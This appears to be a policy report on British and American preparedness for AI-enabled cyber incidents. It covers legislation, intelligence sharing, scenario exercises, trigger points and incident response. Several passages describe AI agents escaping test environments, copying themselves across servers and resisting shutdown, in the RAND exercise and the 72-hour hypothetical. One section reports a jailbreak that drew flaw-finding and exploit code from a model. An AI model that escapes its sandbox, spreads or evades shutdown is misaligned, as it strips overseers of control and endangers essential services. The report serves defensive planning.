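The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give British ministers stronger powers. The government introduced it in November 2025, and the Commons first passed it in June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords are due to take the bill up again on 7 December. As of early December, the bill is therefore close to becoming law, but its main powers to direct regulators and firms would start only after ministers make further regulations.

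The bill updates rules that 12 regulators enforce in sectors such as energy, health, transport and drinking water. Three government papers describe the new powers: *Statement of strategic priorities* (2025), *Power to direct regulators* and *Power to direct regulated entities*.

| Power | Who receives it | What ministers can require | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of priorities | All 12 regulators | Take account of the government's priorities and try to achieve its objectives | Ministers must consult the regulators and put the statement before Parliament |
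| Direction to a regulator | Five regulators outside government departments | Take a specific action by a deadline, such as collecting information from firms | It must be necessary for national security and proportionate |
| Direction to a firm | Operators of essential services, IT suppliers and data centres under the rules | Take a specific action by a deadline, such as searching a network for an intruder | A security breach or other compromise, or the threat of one, must endanger national security |

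Ministers could direct five regulators: the Civil Aviation Authority, Ofcom (communications), Ofgem (energy), the Information Commission and Scotland's drinking water regulator. The power leaves out regulators inside ministries, which ministers can already instruct. After a warning about AI agents in water companies' control rooms, the environment minister could tell the ministry's own drinking water inspectors to look into it in England, while in Scotland the government would need either the regulator's agreement or a formal direction.

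A firm that disobeyed a direction could face a penalty of £17 million or 10 per cent of its turnover, whichever was higher, and up to £100,000 a day if it continued to disobey. Ministers would normally have to consult the firm first, but could skip this if it would harm national security. The firm could challenge the decision in court.

The reporting rules may matter more to a committee that assesses risk than the power to give orders. A firm would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, and the cyber centre would receive both. The rules would also cover serious breaches that had not yet interrupted a service, so the committee would hear about some intruders before they did visible damage.

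The government has tried to adapt the bill to AI during its passage through Parliament. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later regulations would set out the details, after consultation with industry. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

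This is a fair worry about any law that leaves the details until later. But a month after the amendment, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems among the gaps in British law. Ministers could answer Smith's objection by writing a narrow list of reportable incidents and naming the officials who may inspect, but they would still find it hard to enforce British rules in California.

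Regulators also need enough staff to enforce the rules. Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a House of Lords committee on resilience found the bill fell short of what the country needed and urged ministers to make sure regulators had the resources to enforce it. If a regulator has only a handful of cyber inspectors, a ministerial direction may lead to little more than a warning letter to the industry.

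The inspectors also need the right standards. According to Narayan, every organisation affected by the summer's incidents had met its own country's cyber security standards, so an inspector applying those standards would have passed them all. Narayan also said that following existing good practice and monitoring the agents thoroughly would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. The most urgent changes may therefore be to the rules for companies that run AI agents. Ministers are considering whether to make such changes through the cyber centre's guidance, a code of practice or the framework for checking organisations' defences.

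### Sharing secret findings

An informant might tell an intelligence agency that a criminal gang is using a stolen AI model to attack a firm that supplies software to hospitals. The firm's engineers could stop the attack, but they have no security clearance. If the agency tells them everything, the gang may identify the informant.

The agency can write an *unclassified summary*, which includes what the reader should do but leaves out how the agency got its information. In this case the summary might read, "Criminals are exploiting a flaw in your remote-access software. Install the update by Friday and check your records for logins from these addresses." Analysts should write the summary at the same time as the secret report, because agreeing on safe wording later may take days. American agencies often put a "tear line" in a report and write the text below it for people with lower clearance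 or none.

Governments used public warnings of this kind several times in 2026. When ministers sent their open letter to businesses in April, the head of the cyber centre published a matching one in the Financial Times, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. In June, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models capable of devastating cyberattacks were only months away, as Grice (2026) reported for City AM in *'Act now': AI models capable of attacks on governments months away*. Such statements reach everyone at once, but they don't tell a hospital manager, for example, how to respond.

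*Cleared contacts* can hear more. The government vets a few people in each regulator and major firm, and the agencies brief them in a secure room. The contacts can ask questions and explain why a proposed measure wouldn't work. But afterwards they may have to persuade a finance director to spend a million pounds without giving the reason. The agencies should end each briefing by agreeing on a sentence the contacts may repeat to their colleagues. Each contact also needs a deputy, because vetting a replacement is slow.

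A technical agency can also act as an intermediary. The National Cyber Security Centre belongs to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, so its staff can read the secret report and give the software firm a list of internet addresses to block. The firm has to trust the list without seeing the report, but it can start blocking the addresses the same day. Bailey described the centre's threat intelligence and technical expertise as essential to the financial authorities.

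Whether intelligence is shared through a summary, a cleared contact or the cyber centre, someone has to weigh the safety of the source against that of the people at risk. Intelligence officers are likely to give more weight to the source, whom they may know personally. The committee should decide in advance who can overrule them, and how quickly, when a hospital is in danger.

Regulators also have to send information back to the committee, and some of it is confidential. Bailey declined to publish what supervisors had learned about individual firms' defences and described only the sector as a whole. The Bank has to protect what firms tell it in confidence. But if the committee also gets only the overall picture, it may learn that banks are improving on average and miss a large one that is not. The law should let regulators share details about individual firms with a few cleared officials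 who have no role in promoting the industry.

### The American clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 gave the US Treasury 30 days, until 2 July 2026, to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The clearinghouse's task is to bring together information about AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in 2027. It also warned that a central store of sensitive information about models and threats could attract attackers.

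The Treasury is a surprising choice to lead the clearinghouse because the other agencies know more about computer security, but it has close ties to banks, which are among the most likely targets. The National Security Agency's experts are very good at judging how serious a flaw is, but their involvement is more delicate because the agency also uses software flaws to spy on foreign governments. A company that finds a flaw in a popular program may hesitate to report it to the clearinghouse if it suspects that the agency will keep the flaw secret for its own use. The government could reassure companies by promising in writing to tell the software's maker about every flaw they report.

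The Super Intelligence Force has a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection, which can convene prosecutors and consumer regulators but cannot bring cases itself. The Justice Department decides whom to prosecute for federal crimes, and the order directed it to prioritize AI-assisted hacking and fraud under existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission handles deceptive products, and state attorneys general enforce their own states' laws and do not answer to the federal government. The Force's leaders were relying on the powers of these other bodies when they warned AI companies in October, as Stan reported, that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

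The American president has more influence over regulators than British ministers do. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the White House for review, with an exception for monetary policy. This influence makes it easier to arrange a joint response to an AI threat, but it also makes a regulator's finding about a company less convincing when the president has publicly praised or attacked that company.

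### The European Union's exclusion

The European Union's treaties leave national security to each member state. The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, therefore excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private contractor runs them.

The Act does not apply to face-matching software that an intelligence service buys to follow foreign spies, but it does apply if the police later use the same software to look for shoplifters. Nobody had to check the software under the Act while the intelligence service used it, so the police may inherit a system whose errors nobody has recorded. National intelligence laws can fill this gap, but they vary widely, and many predate modern AI.

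The exclusion is reasonable in principle. A market regulator with no clearance can't easily inspect a system for finding spies, and publishing the system's error rate might help spies evade it. But a ministry might call a system "national security" to escape the rules. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that a government cannot set EU law aside merely by invoking national security, but a case can reach the court only if somebody knows the system exists.

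A council in a member state could keep a secret list of all the AI systems its government has excluded and name a security-cleared inspector for each. It also needs its own source of information on the most capable general models, because their developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office in Brussels, while the national government remains responsible for handling any threat to national security.

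### Two procedures with time limits

The US government already has two procedures that force departments with different interests to reach a decision. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. Through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw the government has discovered, so that the maker can repair it, or to keep the flaw secret for spying or police work. "Equities" means the agencies' competing interests. The White House published the current charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2017.

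| Stage | Foreign investment | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The buyer and seller file a notice with the committee, which the Treasury chairs | The agency that found the flaw submits it with a recommendation |
| Sharing | The intelligence agencies assess the threat within 30 days | The process's secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day |
| Ordinary cases | 45 days for a review | Five business days to agree or object |
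| Harder cases | 45 more days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | Seven business days of talks, then a board that meets monthly or sooner |
| Disputes | The president has 15 days to decide | An agency has five business days to contest the board's decision and take it up through the National Security Council's process |
| Afterwards | Agencies monitor any conditions on the deal | The government normally tells the maker within seven business days, or reconsiders a secret flaw every year |

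A US national security review of a difficult foreign investment can take 105 days, or 120 with an extension. Britain's National Security and Investment Act allows 105 working days, about five months, in stages of 30, 30 and 45. These timelines are tolerable for the sale of a factory but slow for AI. The US process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws is a better guide for urgent AI findings, because a disagreement can reach its review board in 13 business days.

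The number of cases could overwhelm the board, however. Anthropic said that by 22 May 2026 its Mythos model had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. If government agencies found as many with similar tools, and only 1 per cent led to a disagreement, the board would have 230 cases. At ten minutes each, they would take more than 38 hours of meetings. The agencies would have to agree on rules for routine cases, such as always telling the maker about a flaw in hospital equipment.

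Time limits force a decision, but it may not last. In December 2024 the members of CFIUS could not agree on whether to let Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, buy U.S. Steel, so they sent the case to President Biden, who blocked the purchase the following January. President Trump approved a revised version that June. The procedure brought the dispute to someone with the authority to settle it, but the outcome depended heavily on who was president.

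A committee on AI could copy the fixed starting point, the short period for objections and the automatic move to a higher level. It should also set a default action if no one responds by the deadline. For example, if testers find that a model can break into a common hospital system, officials would warn the system's maker after five working days unless a department had objected.

### Huawei and Britain's 5G network

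Between 2019 and 2020, Britain's National Security Council had to decide whether Huawei, a Chinese company, could help build the country's 5G mobile networks. British operators had used Huawei's equipment since the mid-2000s, and it was cheap and worked well. Critics feared that the Chinese government could make the company spy on British users or shut down a network.

The council had unusually good technical evidence on Huawei. Since 2010 a centre in Banbury had examined the company's products. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its vetted staff, while a board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversaw the work. In March 2019 the board reported serious and systematic defects in the way Huawei wrote its software, and said it could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state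 had caused the defects, but they were still dangerous because any attacker could exploit the resulting flaws.

The cyber centre thought that Britain could manage the risk if operators kept Huawei out of the *core*, the central systems that control a network and route its traffic. Huawei could still supply parts of the *access network*, the masts and antennas that connect phones to the core. Banning it would have left operators largely dependent on Ericsson and Nokia, itself a risk. Opponents, including the American and Australian governments, replied that 5G would gradually move sensitive functions from the core towards the masts. They also pointed to a Chinese law that requires companies to help the intelligence services. Technical evidence could not settle the argument, which was partly about what China might order Huawei to do in ten years.

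On 23 April 2019 the council met under Theresa May and provisionally agreed to let Huawei supply less sensitive equipment. The Daily Telegraph published the decision the next day and reported that several ministers had objected, including the home, foreign and defence secretaries. Mark Sedwill, the cabinet secretary and National Security Adviser, led an inquiry into the leak. On 1 May the prime minister dismissed Gavin Williamson, the defence secretary, citing "compelling evidence" that he was responsible. Williamson denied leaking the decision, and the police found no grounds for a criminal investigation.

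The leak made a private disagreement public before the council had finished its work. Ministers who had objected could no longer change their minds quietly, and others had reason to say less at the next meeting. In July the government published its review of telecommunications suppliers, proposing stricter security rules in law but putting off the decision on Huawei. British ministers said they needed to understand the effects of the export restrictions that the American government had placed on the company in May.

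On 28 January 2020 the council, now under Boris Johnson, decided that operators had to keep Huawei out of the core and away from sensitive places such as nuclear sites and military bases, and limit its share of the access network to 35 per cent. The cap was a sensible compromise on the evidence available, but it satisfied few of the critics. In March, 38 Conservative MPs voted against their own government to try to remove Huawei by the end of 2022.

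In May 2020 the United States tightened its restrictions, so that factories anywhere in the world needed an American licence to make Huawei's chips with American technology. The cyber centre reviewed the consequences and concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and that Britain could no longer be confident of checking them properly. On 14 July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and to remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers estimated that the January and July restrictions together would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

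Some critics thought the new technical advice was an excuse for giving in to Washington and to rebellious MPs. That pressure was real, but Huawei's supplies had also changed. The more serious criticism is that ministers could have prepared for this change, because they had known since May 2019 that the United States was willing to restrict the company's suppliers. A good paper for the January meeting would have estimated the chance of tighter restrictions and the cost of reversing the decision. A committee choosing an AI supplier for hospitals should ask for the same estimates.

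When the council agreed on the cap in January 2020, ministers had no specific power to impose it, so they relied on guidance and the operators' cooperation. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave operators new security duties, put Ofcom in charge of enforcing them, and let ministers restrict the use of equipment from named suppliers. In October 2022, almost three years after the council's decision, the government used the Act to give 35 operators legal directions about Huawei.

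*UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the UK government proposed adding measures to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that could include a ban on buying from risky suppliers. For AI, the ban would be most useful if ministers could apply it before hospitals and water companies came to depend on a model, because suppliers can be slow to remove afterwards. Operators are taking more than seven years to remove Huawei's 5G equipment.

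## Preparing for incidents and decisions: scenarios, exercises and trigger points

Ministers could have estimated how likely the United States was to tighten its restrictions on Huawei. For other risks, such as AI agents that copy themselves from one company's servers to another's, experts' estimates may differ a hundredfold, and nobody can show who is right. A committee can still prepare for such a risk by looking for measures that would help in several quite different futures.

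### Planning without a probability

Officials first pick two or three important questions that nobody can answer with confidence, such as how fast AI will improve and whether the main danger will come from people or from AI systems. They then write three to five *scenarios*, each a page on how the next two years could go. The scenarios should differ enough that a plan made for one could fail in another. A reasonable worst-case scenario instead describes a single bad event so that a department can score it.

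Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) took counter-terrorism and pandemic planning as models for preparing for AI emergencies, because people in those fields plan for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they will come. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that national security leaders rarely get to choose what to care about. George W. Bush's administration, for example, meant to reduce America's commitments abroad until the attacks of September 2001.

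Next, officials test each policy against every scenario. In the invented example below, each figure is a policy's total cost, including the damage it fails to prevent. The last scenario resembles what happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

| Cost in £ billion | Slow progress | Criminals with cheap AI | Runaway agents | Foreign supplier cut off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
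| No new measures | 0 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| AI defences from one foreign supplier | 1 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Offline back-ups and staff trained to work by hand | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

*Regret* is the difference between a policy's cost in a scenario and the cost of the best policy for that scenario. If criminals get cheap AI, no new measures would cost £8 billion and the best policy would cost £2 billion, so the regret is £6 billion. The back-ups are the best policy in only one of the four scenarios, but their regret is never more than £2 billion, and ministers could choose them without agreeing on how likely any scenario is.

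Sometimes ministers need only a rough idea of the odds. If slow progress and criminals were the only possible scenarios, back-ups would waste £2 billion under slow progress and save £4 billion if criminals struck. Doing nothing would be cheaper on average only if slow progress were more than two-thirds likely. A minister who can't say whether the chance of slow progress is 20 or 50 per cent can still tell that back-ups are cheaper on average.

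The results depend on which scenarios officials choose. A department that dislikes back-ups could leave out the scenario with runaway agents, or add one in which the back-ups fail. At least one scenario should therefore come from someone outside government with no budget at stake. The worst scenario may also deserve extra weight. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian research centre CIGI, recommends that governments act at once on the most challenging scenarios, because these are becoming more plausible and could arrive soon. I would still begin with measures that help in most scenarios, since ministers can approve them this month, and then fund a few cheap ones that help only in the worst.

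### Running an exercise for ministers

A *tabletop exercise* is a rehearsal in which people talk through an invented crisis as news of it arrives. It tests whether a plan works when ministers are short of time and facts.

The organisers first write an objective that the group could fail to meet, such as "Within 30 minutes, ministers decide whether hospitals should switch to paper records, and know who can give the order." An objective like "Raise awareness of AI risk" is too vague. They then write a sequence of timed events, which planners call *injects*, each of which forces a decision. The plan below fits into two hours.

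| Time | Event | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The facilitator explains the rules and the objective | None |
| 0:10 | A foreign government cuts off the AI model that 40 hospitals use to manage their records | Should they switch to paper? |
| 0:35 | The cyber centre finds intruders at the hospitals' software supplier and cannot tell whether they are people or AI agents | Should every hospital disconnect from the supplier? |
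| 1:00 | A newspaper blames the wrong country | What should ministers say in public? |
| 1:15 | The supplier offers an untested replacement model and wants an answer in 15 minutes | Accept it? |
| 1:35 | The facilitator stops the clock | What did ministers wish they had prepared? |

A notetaker keeps a *decision log*, with one entry for each decision. An entry might read: "0:48. The health minister told all 40 hospitals to disconnect. Known: intruders at the supplier. Not known: whether they had reached any hospital. The defence minister disagreed. The health ministry is to confirm within the hour." The log records what people knew when they decided, which they tend to misremember once they know the outcome. Officials should use the same form in a real emergency.

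Ministers should play themselves in the exercise, because if they send deputies, it will test the deputies instead. The facilitator also shouldn't let anyone spend ten minutes arguing that the scenario is unrealistic, which is an easy way to avoid a hard choice.

The secretariat should circulate a two-page report within a fortnight of an exercise, assign each gap to a lead department with a deadline, and rerun the part that went worst within six months. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016 but had not acted on all the lessons when COVID-19 arrived.

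### What AI exercises have found

RAND, an American research organisation, has run the largest published series of AI crisis exercises. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of playing time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025.

The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator played the National Security Adviser. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation, so the format is practical for ministers. In the first turn, a cyberattack hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack.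 The agents were spreading worldwide, had begun to take over factories and did not communicate.

The four groups had 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the last run, all 11 players were current or former officials.

In every run the players argued about who was responsible, because each answer called for a different and incompatible response. If China had attacked, they would want to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists had, they would want China in a coalition, and if a rogue AI had, they would quickly need China's help to close down networks. They therefore looked for steps that made sense in all three cases, and settled on strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised,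 and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The players also weren't sure whether the government could order a large shutdown, which systems to shut down first, or how that would affect the economy. They wanted shutdown plans agreed with companies, back-up systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing. One group noticed that the agents might have compromised the telephone network that officials would use to organise the response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

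These results show what experienced people wanted, but they are weak evidence of what would work, since nobody tested whether an isolated data centre would have stopped the agents. The designers also chose to make a rogue AI the culprit, so the exercise provides no evidence of how likely that is. The finding about shutdowns is the most useful for a committee because officials can check it immediately by asking who has the power to disconnect a data centre.

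Two other exercises filled gaps in RAND's design. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes one for people from industry, universities and think tanks. It began with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company might be losing control of a system, and signs of foreign interference came later. Players could therefore still prevent the disaster, whereas RAND's exercise began with 26 people dead. In a half-day simulation at Georgia Tech, faculty members represented companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as governments, and faced a possible biological attack together with cyberattacks. A national committee should also include company roles in its exercises, ideally played by real company staff, since the companies will have most of the facts in a real emergency and may not want to share them.

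### Trigger points

A *trigger point* obliges the committee to meet or act, so officials don't have to persuade busy ministers that something is urgent. It needs an observable event, a threshold agreed in advance, someone who must report the event, a group that must meet, and options prepared before the meeting. Here are three draft trigger points for a British committee.

| | Evaluation result | Incident | Intelligence report |
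|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | A model takes over a copy of a hospital network | AI agents enter an outside system without its owner's permission | A hostile state or criminal gang has a copy of an unreleased frontier model |
| Threshold | At least 3 successes in 20 attempts with safeguards on, and no model already on release does as well | The agents are still running an hour after the company tried to stop them, or an essential service is affected | Two independent sources, or one source and technical evidence |
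| Who reports | The AI Security Institute, within 24 hours | The company, to the National Cyber Security Centre, within two hours | The agency with the intelligence, the same day |
| Who must meet | The deputy chair and the health, home and AI ministers, within two days | COBR, within three hours of the report | The chair and the ministers for the intelligence agencies, within a day |
| Options ready | Ask the developer to delay the release, or pay for emergency repairs at hospitals | Disconnect named machines, move hospitals to paper, call foreign governments | Warn the developer, tell allies, bring forward software repairs |

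A trigger requires a meeting, but participants do not have to adopt any of the options presented. A trigger that automatically banned a model would give too much power to whoever ran the test.

### The order against Anthropic's models

The American government acted without an agreed trigger in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners, had fewer. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

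On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own foreign staff, could use the models. The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented an Anthropic customer in a suit against the order, reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, although the letter had not told it to switch them off.

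Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that the letter gave:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to inform a particular company that it needs a licence, because an item might otherwise reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter.

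Neither ground fits easily. The second concerns certain countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, Canadians as well as Russians. Both also require an export, and the department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet without receiving its code was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model. The government could reply that a rival can ask a model millions of questions and train its own on the answers. But the regulations do not count releasing a finished program to a foreigner in America as an export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the original code from it. The essay concludes that the legal basis was novel and uncertain.

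No court has settled the question. The customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos again, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it withdrew the controls. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

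The order may well have been a false alarm. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. The company has an interest in saying so, but government testers could check the claim in an afternoon. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also confirmed that no other agency had reviewed it, because is-informed letters do not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments would have had a say in an ordinary licence application.

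The government was right to want a fast way of stopping access, and if the jailbreak had exposed everything Mythos could do, 18 days would have been valuable. But it was wrong to use such a drastic measure first. It could have asked Anthropic to block all hacking-related requests for a few days while testers compared Fable with older models. That would have let customers in allied countries keep a tool that some were using for defence.

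### False alarms and outdated thresholds

The draft evaluation trigger would have caught this problem because it tests whether models already released can do the same thing. Anthropic has proposed a similar test as part of a scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A government could adopt these criteria but should have its own testers apply them.

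Some false alarms come from chance. Suppose a model's true success rate against the hospital network is 5 per cent, which ministers have decided to tolerate. It still has about an 8 per cent chance of succeeding at least 3 times in 20 attempts, enough to set off the trigger. If the Institute tests 12 such models a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 61 per cent. A more dangerous model, with a true success rate of 20 per cent, has a 79 per cent chance of setting off the trigger.

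Testers could run a second set of 20 attempts and require both sets to reach the threshold. The false alarm rate would fall to about 0.6 per cent per model, but the trigger would detect the dangerous model only 63 per cent of the time. It is better to hold the meeting after the first set and wait for the results of the second before imposing any restriction on the developer.

The committee should set low thresholds for meeting and much higher ones for ordering restrictions, because a meeting costs much less. An action is worth taking when it cuts the expected loss by more than it costs. A meeting that costs £10,000 and could save £100 million is worthwhile if the chance of that saving is more than one in 10,000. A restriction that costs businesses £50 million and could save the same amount needs a chance of more than 50 per cent. If ministers meet for nothing every month they will stop coming,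 so the secretariat should also count the false alarms each year.

Thresholds go out of date as models improve. If the best model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert three hours, and the threshold is 24 hours, models will reach it after three doublings. That takes two years if the length of task they can complete doubles every eight months, and 15 months if it doubles every five. From then on, every new model will set off the trigger. The secretariat should give each threshold an expiry date and have the next one ready. It should not raise a threshold just because officials are tired of the alarms. Ministers should first record what has made the old level safe, for example that hospitals have fixed their security flaws.

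### Reporting incidents and near misses

A trigger is useless if nobody reports the event. The Council on Foreign Relations called for agreed procedures for notifying the government, noting that OpenAI's agents had got into a range of institutions around the world besides Hugging Face. According to Stan, the reporting system that Emil Michael is to build for America's Super Intelligence Force should provide early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective action.

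That warning suits serious incidents but could discourage companies from reporting a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. For example, an AI agent might try to leave its test environment and be stopped only by the last safeguard. Serious AI accidents are still rare, so near misses are the best source of early lessons, and companies can easily hide them.

Aviation has had a partial solution for decades. American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI scheme could work similarly, with companies reporting to the testers and facing penalties only if they hide or delay reports. Companies should also state how many hours their agents ran. Without that figure, a rise from 10 reports to 40 could mean that the agents have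 become more dangerous, people are using more of them, or staff have become more honest. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers foster robust safety cultures, which a reporting scheme would both depend on and encourage.

California's Senate Bill 53 is among the laws that mention loss of control, according to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. As enacted in 2025, it gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. The 15-day deadline is far too long for incidents in which the AI agents involved are still running.

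Britain began planning late. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked what mechanisms coordinated the government's preparations for loss of control. In his March reply, Narayan described the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment work, but named no mechanism. When the government turned to agent incidents and near-miss reporting in October, the Cabinet Office said it would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to report.

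### The attack on the work and pensions ministry

On Thursday 26 November 2026, someone launched a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's state pension and most working-age benefits. The ministry took its online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. The website for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, returned on 2 December, while online services for pensions and disability payments stayed down, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*.

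The government had trouble saying what had happened. Martin (2026) compared ministers' statements in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*. On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that the signs pointed to AI tools, then said later in the same answer, "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Downing Street said only that the evidence suggested an AI-enabled attack. Nobody explained whether AI had helped human hackers or AI agents had carried out the attack themselves, or which agency had made the assessment.

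The response depends on whether people used AI tools or agents acted alone. Police look for the people in the first case, while somebody may have to find and stop the agents in the second. RAND's players had the same difficulty. A single agreed sentence with a confidence level, used by every minister, would have avoided the confusion.

Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause. The ministry was to hold an expert-led review to find lessons for the rest of government, and the cabinet secretary was to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Each inquiry has a sensible purpose, but engineers could easily have to answer the same questions three times while they are still restoring services, so one official should collect the evidence for all three.

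The attack also exposed a gap in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Its 24-hour reporting rule leaves out government services, so a water company would be legally required to report an attack but the ministry that pays the nation's pensions would not. The government now plans an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should cover government services too, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

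### The first 72 hours

As of early December, Britain had not published a plan for an incident involving AI agents. The hypothetical case below shows how existing bodies and laws could handle one, and where they fall short.

A London company is testing AI agents on rented servers. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, an engineer sees that several agents have left the test environment and entered the network of a firm that supplies hospital software. Some have copied themselves to a second hosting company and to servers abroad.

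| Hours | What happens | Who decides | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The company shuts down the agents it can reach and calls the National Cyber Security Centre | The company's duty manager | The company's control of its own systems |
| 1–3 | The centre and the AI Security Institute confirm that copies are still running, and the centre declares a national incident | The centre's duty director | None needed |
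| 3–8 | COBR meets and asks both hosting companies to disconnect a list of machines | The minister in the chair | A request, which the hosts can meet under their contracts with customers |
| 8–24 | Hospitals disconnect from the supplier and use paper, while the intelligence agencies look for more copies | Hospital managers, and a secretary of state for warrants | Owners' control, and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 |
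| 24–48 | One host refuses to disconnect its machines, and ministers consider ordering it to | Senior ministers | The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, if the case meets its tests |
| 48–72 | Authorities abroad deal with the copies there, and engineers reconnect clean systems one at a time | Foreign governments, and each system's owner | The law of each country |

One named official should be able to declare the incident at night without asking a minister. Waiting for agreement could give the agents several more hours to spread. If the incident turns out to be minor, the official can withdraw the declaration on Saturday morning with little harm done.

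No single organisation has all the facts. The AI company knows what it told the agents to do and has records of their actions until they left. The hosting companies know which machines are running and who is paying for them. The software firm can see what the agents touched, and the intelligence agencies may know whether a hostile state is involved. The cyber centre should keep one shared account, updated every few hours, with a separate list of what nobody knows. The AI company's lawyers may tell its engineers to say little, so in the first hour ministers should ask its chief executive to name one engineer who can speak freely. Everyone also needs a printed list of telephone numbers and a way to talk that does not rely on networks the agents may have entered.

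The legal powers are weaker than many ministers would expect. The basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person who knowingly seeks unauthorised access, so the police may have no suspect if nobody wanted the agents to break in. The Investigatory Powers Act lets the intelligence agencies get into machines to gather information, with a warrant that a judge must normally approve first but can review up to three working days later in an urgent case. This helps the agencies find the copies but does not give them a general power to switch off other people's computers.

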